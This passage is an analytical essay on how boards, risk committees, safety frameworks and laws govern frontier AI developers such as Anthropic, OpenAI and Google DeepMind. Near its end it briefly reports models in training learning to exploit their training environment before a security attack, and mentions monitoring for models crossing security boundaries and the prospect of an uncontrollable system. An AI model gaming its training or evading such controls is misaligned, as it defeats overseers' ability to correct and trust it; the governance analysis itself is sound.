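Two failed advisory boards show how much the details matter. In 2019 Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, lasted longer, but nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project at about the same time, so an advisory board may have some influence even as most of its members leave.

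Meta's Oversight Board was the only board Schuett and colleagues found that could make binding decisions. Meta funds it through a trust several years in advance, so that the company cannot threaten to withhold the next year's money. But its binding rulings concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it has no power over model releases.

Schuett and colleagues think other parts of a company could do anything an ethics board does. They see it as an additional "layer of defense", most useful where there is no internal audit. A developer that can afford only one of the two should probably choose the auditors, who work full-time and can see the company's records.

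### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, all of them AI safety experts from universities, AI laboratories or other private companies.

Fan and Nguyen base their safety committee on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and internal audit and handles complaints about accounting. The safety committee would have similar powers over safety audits. It would recommend a compliance system to the full board, require periodic audits and hold managers to the results, with help from experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would burden startups that need their money to build models, but they think the danger justifies it.

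Neither OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) nor Anthropic's safety and risk committee would qualify under the proposal, because neither consists entirely of AI safety experts. But the proposal is weaker than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because it does not explicitly let the committee stop a release.

Companies would also struggle to find enough committee members. Many people who understand frontier safety work for the developers, own shares in them or receive research funding from them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association publish a list of candidates, but that body represents investors who profit from the companies the committees would restrain. A startup could escape one state's rule by incorporating in another, unless many states passed the same law.

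### What the framework study measured

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the scoring and two others reviewed it.

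Stelling and colleagues judged only the text of each framework. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something, and good practices missing from the framework received no credit. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework. G42 ranked third overall and second on governance. They disclose SaferAI's work with G42 and published the reasoning behind every score.

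Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% on board-level risk committees. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approved the policy and received test reports but had no risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

Naver scored 90% because its framework gives the final decision to the board or risk management committee. The framework scored only 10% overall, the second-lowest result, so directors have clear authority but the framework does not require the company to send them much.

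The lower levels were weaker still. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a job in detail. Seven scored zero for internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

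The best evidence for copying other industries comes from combining the companies' strongest provisions. A company that adopted the best available provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis would give a score of only 39%. Stelling and colleagues infer that good governance methods already exist but most companies have not adopted them, while some methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

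### The AI Safety Index

The latest governance grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

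| Developer | Framework study, risk governance | Framework study, board risk committee | Index grade, governance and accountability | Later or missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | B | Its board had a safety and risk committee by October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | C | A second AI researcher joined the SSC in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | C- | Alphabet created a risk committee in October 2025, but its published remit omits dangerous capabilities |
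| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | D+ | No dedicated safety committee in its 2025 filings |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | F | Neither committee that SpaceX planned for its listing covers AI safety |

Anthropic's 25% is out of date because Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. A new score might be higher on board oversight and lower elsewhere. Other companies' board scores would probably change little.

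The two scorecards, which measure different things, rank Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in opposite orders on governance. Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and only one covers the company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic's B is weak evidence about its directors. The index covers risk governance in its safety frameworks category, where Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

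The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They objected, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three review councils, but Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

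### One failed test, from the team to the board

Suppose a developer with all three lines is ten days from releasing a model, and its policy requires the safeguards to block at least 99% of expert attempts to get help making a biological weapon. This example is invented, but each step follows ordinary practice in other industries.

The safeguards team finds that 6% of attempts get through. It records the failure in the company's risk register, trains the model to refuse those requests and runs the test again. Now only 0.5% get through, and the product manager wants to go ahead.

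The second-line risk team notices that the engineers retested the model on the same requests they had used to fix it. The team writes new requests, and 3% of them succeed. The chief risk officer refuses to approve the release. The chief executive disagrees, pointing out that a rival's safeguards are worse and that its next model is due within days, so the chief risk officer takes the matter to the board's risk committee.

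The directors cannot settle the technical argument themselves, so they ask the head of internal audit how reliable the company's retests have been. The auditors have reviewed the last four releases and found the same shortcut in two of them, so the committee now knows that this was a habit. It delays the release until the model passes a test on fresh requests, and orders the risk team to keep a set of test requests that the engineers never see. Three months later, the auditors check that the risk team has done so.

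At a real frontier developer, the first team might never report the case to anyone else. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. If the policy had required only "robust" safeguards, the engineers could have called their first fix good enough, and nobody would have had a clear failure to report.

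The policy might also have permitted the chief executive's argument about the rival. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy also lets the company take competitors' risks into account.

### Do these controls change decisions?

A developer can earn points for a good written policy and then ignore it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version omitted those thresholds.

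Before it collapsed in 2008, Lehman Brothers had risk limits, stress tests and a risk committee of directors, which met twice a year in 2006 and 2007. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that managers had raised the limits when the bank exceeded them and had left commercial property and other risky investments out of the stress tests.

Large American banks whose risk staff had more authority before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), where they scored banks on measures such as the chief risk officer's rank, the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and the experience of the board's risk committee.

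Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid similarly found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive lost less in the financial crisis. Standard measures of corporate governance mostly had either no significant association with performance or a negative one. This is probably the best evidence that controls inside a company matter more than the make-up of its board, though cautious banks may simply be more likely to choose strong risk officers.

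The evidence since 2008 is less encouraging. René Stulz and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021) that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be useful, because its job is to keep the bank near the level of risk it has chosen, which may be high.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a risk committee but went without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. When its model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Boeing created a board committee for aircraft safety in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

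The formal existence of a risk committee is therefore weak evidence of safety. A senior risk officer who reports directly to the board is better evidence. The nearest equivalent at a frontier developer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first or second line of defence. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had the seniority that the bank studies found useful, but he also helped lead the research whose risks he was supposed to check, and a bank would not normally make its head of lending the chief risk officer.

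## The case that boards yield to commercial pressure and need law behind them

Several legal scholars, and two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, think voluntary arrangements of any kind will eventually yield to commercial pressure unless the law also binds the company. They argue that a developer depends on investors, suppliers and staff who gain when it grows, and that these people will prevail whatever the charter says. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily keeps the person who checks its research separate from the people who lead it, whereas large American banks have independent risk officers because regulators required them.

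### How amoral drift works

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They meant the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time, even if many of their stockholders care about them. It works like this:

1. A bidder offers a premium for a responsible company, and plans to recover the money by dropping some costly good practice.
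2. Each stockholder dislikes the plan but owns too few shares to affect the result. He therefore feels little responsibility for it and sells.
3. Directors who foresee such a bid drop the practice first, so that a bidder has nothing to gain. Many also believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

Hart and Zingales suggested defences such as protective charter provisions, supervoting stock and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power from ordinary stockholders, and Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of them.

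*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the danger at the two companies came from "superstakeholders", its word for employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. According to the chapter, the companies had instead guarded against scattered stockholders, which they did not have because they were private.

A startup seldom has enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so it pays partly in shares. Employees and suppliers without shares tend to prefer caution, because they want their jobs to last and their bills paid, but owning shares lets them gain from the company taking bigger risks. Unlike ordinary stockholders, they can also halt the company by walking out or switching off the servers. A board that puts the mission first may therefore face opponents whom the company cannot replace.

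The chapter's main evidence is Altman's return to OpenAI after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Those staff had a lot of money at stake, as a share sale that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. But this is one case, and the chapter presents its explanation as speculation. Employees may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board.

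The theory applies differently to Anthropic now that the company is public. A hostile bidder cannot win, because the trust and the founders hold the deciding votes. Employees can see their share price every day, which probably makes them more alert to anything that might lower it. But a company with more than $100 billion in cash no longer has to pay people in stock.

The chapter also points out that the stockholders who can sue Anthropic's trustees have little reason to do so if the trustees allow something profitable but unsafe.

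### Pay, bonds and their limits

The chapter considers two remedies that a company could adopt by itself. One is to link pay to safety by granting shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals, usually over three years. The board would normally measure safety, but it may already have yielded to commercial pressure. Studies of pay linked to social and environmental goals have found that companies set targets their executives almost always reach. The chapter suggests that an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge whether the goals have been met. Even then, a researcher whose shares vest in three years would have no financial reason to worry about harm that might occur in ten years.

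The company could instead issue bonds that give it a financial reason to keep to its mission. With one kind, it would not have to repay investors if it met its social goals. With another, investors would accept low interest, but their loan would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the other shareholders. Either kind would raise cash to pay staff who might otherwise want stock.

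Few investors want such bonds. The chapter assumed that a private startup could not offer them to the general public. Anthropic now could, but a $5 billion issue would cover less than 1% of what the company has committed to spend.

Both remedies also depend on people who already care about the mission. Staff and investors who don't care about it can move to a less careful developer. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

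### When guardians of a mission lose

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think a board that resists commercial pressure may leave its mission worse off. Gioino (2026) describes their example, Ben & Jerry's, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

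In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold pension holdings in Unilever, whose shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, though some of that fall was due to an unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, against the directors' wishes. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

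Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his seat and the directors who most doubted him lost theirs. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found their own AI companies and gave neither company a guardian of this kind. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, and Anthropic's trust has not yet been through such a fight.

### Tallarita and the former OpenAI directors

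Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, drew five lessons from the events at OpenAI, which Board Agenda summarised:

- A company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of executives as well as investors.
- Even inventive structures will struggle to contain the profit motive.
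- Independent directors also need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions.
- The best hope for private governance may be to make safety profitable.
- Boards need "cognitive distance", meaning directors who do not see the risks the way AI developers do.

He also warned that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". It might help during a transition, but if an AI system became uncontrollable, a safety-minded board would be too late to switch it off.

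In November 2026 Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing with Kevin Frazier on a *Lawfare* podcast. Their subjects included the trust, the unequal share classes, and what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in "stark tension with profit" (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). By the first of Tallarita's 2023 lessons, Anthropic does well on investors, who have almost no say, but worse on executives, because the founders control the general vote.

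Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were OpenAI directors when the board dismissed Altman and left soon afterwards, reached a similar conclusion from experience. Writing in *The Economist* in May 2024, they said they had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure might be a model for others. They now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and wanted governments to start regulating at once. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, rejected their criticisms in the same magazine. Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending the dismissal, but they were also admitting that the kind of board they had served on did not work.

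### Computing bills

Developers order computing capacity years before they know what their models will earn. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a November 2 filing. An amendment eight days later put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

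Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, pointed out that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, although it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

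Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take in slightly less in a year than the $70.7 billion due. But Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the offering added about $117 billion, so the directors could hold back one model for several months without risking default.

Holding back a whole generation of models would be much harder. Between late 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average nearly $120 billion a year, which would use up much of the company's cash at today's revenue. The decision to approve the next big computing contract is therefore the most exposed to this pressure, because each contract makes later delays more expensive.

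### Shares held by staff and directors

A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price from the offer price would cost each co-founder about $2 billion, though most of that loss would fall on the causes they have pledged their shares to. Thousands of employees have smaller stakes that may matter more to them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described tension at the company between people drawn by its safety mission and people hoping to profit from the listing.

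Owning shares can influence people's decisions even when they act in good faith. When a safety test gives an ambiguous result, an engineer or director who would lose money from a delay may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing. Owning shares can also encourage care, because a public disaster would wipe out much of their value. That incentive is strongest for accidents that would be quick, visible and easy to trace to the company, and weak for harms that appear after people have sold their shares or that nobody can attribute to one model.

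Anthropic's mission has not yet hurt its stock price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because the company has to balance their interests against a public purpose. On November 20 the stock closed at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price.

### Competition

Competition has already changed at least one important policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It explained, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the directors could have refused this one.

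This may have been the right decision, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing the same way. The company says it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it will not slow down alone. In November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

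AI developers do not always yield to commercial pressure. Also in February 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military use of its models after the Pentagon threatened penalties. But those limits covered only one customer's use of the models, and keeping them did not require the company to fall behind in research.

### Suppliers who own shares

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, will receive at least $121.3 billion from it for computing, and competes with it through Gemini. Google gains as a supplier if Anthropic trains more models, but it might gain as a competitor if Anthropic slowed down. Outsiders cannot easily tell which interest would matter more in a dispute.

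Suppliers' shares carry no general vote, so any influence they have comes from contracts. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Under terms like that, a board that held back a model could lose financing as well as sales. The chipmaker Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay chip rent, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic added all the interest, the debt would double in about eight years.

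AMD, another chip company, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Google and AMD have since paid in advance part of what they promised, leaving $10 billion and $2.5 billion, respectively, still subject to conditions, according to Zinner. He also cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. More likely, managers plan around the targets, and directors never see a proposal that would miss them.

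### What the law now requires inside a developer

A legal requirement can help directors who want to be careful. They can tell investors and staff that they have no choice, and if rivals are under the same rule, caution puts the company at less of a disadvantage. Existing rules mostly cover disclosure and procedure.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on internal governance. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter asks each company to allocate four responsibilities:

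- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the process is adequate and informs the overseeing body.

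A company that does all this is presumed to have met the code's requirement. In 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would not have satisfied the third item unless another executive did the monitoring.

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of an American AI law sending safety information directly to a board. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices for ensuring it is carried out. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

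| Rule | Timing | What the company must do | What falls to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signed voluntarily. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of severe risks | A board committee or other independent body oversees the process |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | They receive staff reports at least quarterly |
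| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | They oversee the company's compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Hire independent auditors every year | They oversee the company's compliance |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Fan and Nguyen proposed requiring boards to have a committee of safety experts, but none of the four rules does so.

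These laws could still make directors easier to sue. In California, a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. If its directors received repeated reports of this and did nothing, a stockholder would have a stronger claim that they had failed in their oversight duty.

But the company writes the framework, and SB 53 lets it weaken a promise without anyone's permission as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Making promises binding may even encourage companies to make vaguer ones.

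The American penalties are also small. Fines can reach $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $1 million for a first violation under New York's law. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that would be about $2 billion.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

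In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and he and Altman both promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

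Such a wait would apply to a model's use inside the company, so the developer could presumably keep selling the model, which would make the wait easier to afford than a delayed release. It would also take the decision away from boards when competition makes waiting hardest.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival, and it can lobby over the details. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, defends outside regulation of how companies use AI and warns against letting corporations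 undermine it.

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against some parts of the plan than others. A compulsory wait hurts the company with the strongest model most, and may let others catch up. Rules that apply only above $500 million in revenue exempt small companies. A power to approve training runs is more worrying, because an incumbent with good contacts in government might get approval faster. Toner and McCauley had also warned about capture and wanted policymakers to write the rules independently of the leading companies.

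Some supporters of regulation would want it even if boards could resist every commercial pressure, because boards would still have no public mandate for their decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, criticises the document in which Anthropic sets out its models' values, arguing that a company's judgment cannot replace democratic governance. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, in Tech Policy Press, blames Congress for leaving the country with unreliable self-regulation.

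### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer something a developer could do before any law passes. Their paper of October 2026 argues that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. They want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

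1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable for going ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems are producing new ones too quickly for people to check?

An acceptable answer must name a person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the organisation has used or tested. They call a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

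As a first step, a developer would publish a map of who holds each power and a register of its important decisions. Each entry in the register would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would write the entry before acting and add what happened afterwards. The register would include decisions made well before release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

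An outside supervisor would read the full register, and the public would get a summary that names the person who decided but not the people who objected. Later, a contract would give the supervisor the power to stop the work, and eventually a law would make the arrangement permanent. The developer would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a single identifiable person to be responsible for each decision, which is hard to apply to boards because directors decide as a group. A company could solve this by naming the executive who proposed a release and recording how each director voted. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which by its chair's account has twice asked for a delay, would already meet part of their standard, but OpenAI would also have to publish names, dates and numbers.

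Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging, but a list of safeguards that people still remember leaves out those that a single company tried and then dropped. A developer could also publish a perfect register and carry on as before, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a record without consequences would be "decoration".

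### Slow laws, and boards that still have to carry them out

Defenders of boards reply that legislation takes too long. The first Illinois audits will start in 2028, and OpenAI forecasts that it might have fully automated its research by then. Legislators also have to guess what to regulate, whereas a board can respond to a test result the same week. These are good reasons to want a capable board in the meantime, as Tallarita concedes, but they don't refute his claim that the board will give way when the stakes are highest.

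A stronger reply is that most of these laws rely on the company's own management. Officials have no staff inside the laboratory, so they depend on the developer to notice when an agent behaves strangely, classify the event as serious and report it within 72 hours or 15 days. If managers classify it as minor, the reporting deadline never applies. An Illinois auditor may find that a company has been ignoring its framework, but unless the state goes to court, the directors will decide what to do about it.

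## Do directors learn what they need to know about frontier research?

Directors depend on managers for facts, much as regulators do, and each company's own policies determine much of what they hear.

### Which research decisions reach a board

Four decisions matter most: whether to start or continue a large training run, whether to use a new model inside the company (internal deployment), whether to release it, and whether to change the safety policy. The table shows who makes each decision. The Anthropic column is based on version 2.2 of its policy, in force until February 2026, and the Google DeepMind column is based on version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025.

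| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Senior research and safety leaders can each veto it. **Board informed:** the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can read the safety case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. **Board informed** if the model may need stronger safeguards | No named decision-maker. **Board absent** |
| Internal deployment | Chief executive or a delegate. **Board informed** in general terms | Same as for training | An unnamed "governance function" reviews some cases. **Board absent** |
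| Public release | Chief executive or a delegate. **Board informed,** and the SSC can halt it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. **Board informed** beforehand if the model may need stronger safeguards | An unnamed "governance function". **Board absent** |
| Change to the policy | Company leaders. **Board informed** of material changes | **Board approves,** after consulting the trust | No stated role for directors. **Board absent** |

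A change to Anthropic's policy is the only decision in the table that needs a board's approval. For the other decisions, directors hear about them, can ask about them or have no stated role. Google DeepMind doesn't name the decision-maker, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the industry who has the final decision or a veto.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal group that recommends safeguards. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The framework does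 not list what the SSC must receive, so its members may have to know about a problem before they can ask about it.

In practice, directors receive more than that minimum. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, would get regular technical reports on later models, and would meet its safety and security teams. It also said the full board would get periodic briefings. Most of this information still comes from people who work for the chief executive.

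In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. According to 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague must look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The SSC can read the case but has no veto under these guidelines, which OpenAI was still introducing.

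The dissent report is probably the most useful document in the process for a director, because its author's job is to find what the training team got wrong.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for any board to take part. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up monitoring that pages its safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Directors can approve a rule like that in advance and check later how often staff followed it.

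Changes to OpenAI's policies take longer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lets the Safety Advisory Group, senior safety and security staff, lawyers and executives propose changes. The legal department runs the process. Managers present material changes to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the changes don't need either body's approval. If managers loosened a safety threshold, the directors would find out, but the change would stand unless they stepped in to reverse it.

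Anthropic's directors have more say over the policy, but they also mainly receive decisions about particular models rather than make them. Version 2.2 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the trust before going ahead. Version 3 added public risk reports every three to six months, so directors now get at least one regular account that outsiders can also read.

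Directors generally have the most power over release, which comes last, but training and internal use can be dangerous well before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Not For Private Gain traces the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, to about two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment.

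### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why a stricter board can know less. Directors advise the chief executive and also monitor her. They need information from her to advise well, but the same information makes it easier to overrule her. If she expects them to use it that way, she tells them less. A company may therefore do better with a friendlier board that interferes less, because she will tell it more.

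Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper revised in August 2026, build a related model in which the chief executive risks her job rather than her control of a project. She has found a possible deal but cannot assess it correctly. If she asks the board, the directors solve the problem with probability *q*, and she earns a bonus *w* if they succeed. But asking shows that she needed help. With probability *π* the board is tough enough to replace her, and she loses *B*, the value she puts on keeping the job. If she says nothing, she gets no bonus and keeps the job. She asks only if

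*qw* + (1 − *π*)*B* ≥ *B*, or equivalently *π* ≤ *qw*/*B*.

A board can only be so tough before the chief executive stops talking to it. It can be tougher if she gets better advice or a bigger bonus, but must be gentler if her job is more valuable to her.

This illustration uses the values behind Ferreira and Li's charts, multiplied by 1,000. The bonus is 40, the job is worth 48 to her, and the directors solve 60% of the problems she brings them. The last column adds an AI adviser she can consult privately, which solves 20% of the problems she can't solve herself.

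| Chance that the board replaces her if she asks | Her payoff from asking | Payoff from silence, no AI | Payoff from silence, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 48 | 56 |
| 50% | 48 | 48 | 56 |
| 75% | 36 | 48 | 56 |

Without AI, she is willing to ask if her chance of losing her job is at most 50%. A board with a 75% chance of replacing her can't act on the problem because it never hears about it, even though it looks the toughest of the three.

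The AI adviser gives her more reason to stay silent, because she now has some chance of earning the bonus without telling anyone about her problems. The limit falls to (*q* − *κ*)*w*/*B*, where *κ* is the AI's success rate, here one third. She no longer tells a board with a 50% chance of replacing her about her problems, as she did before. The company could get her to speak up again by raising the bonus to 60, but Ferreira and Li show that its best choice is a friendlier board and a smaller bonus. In this example, the chance of replacement that is best for the company falls from 50% to about 28%. The company is worse off, and she is no better off, because the lower pay cancels out the extra job security.

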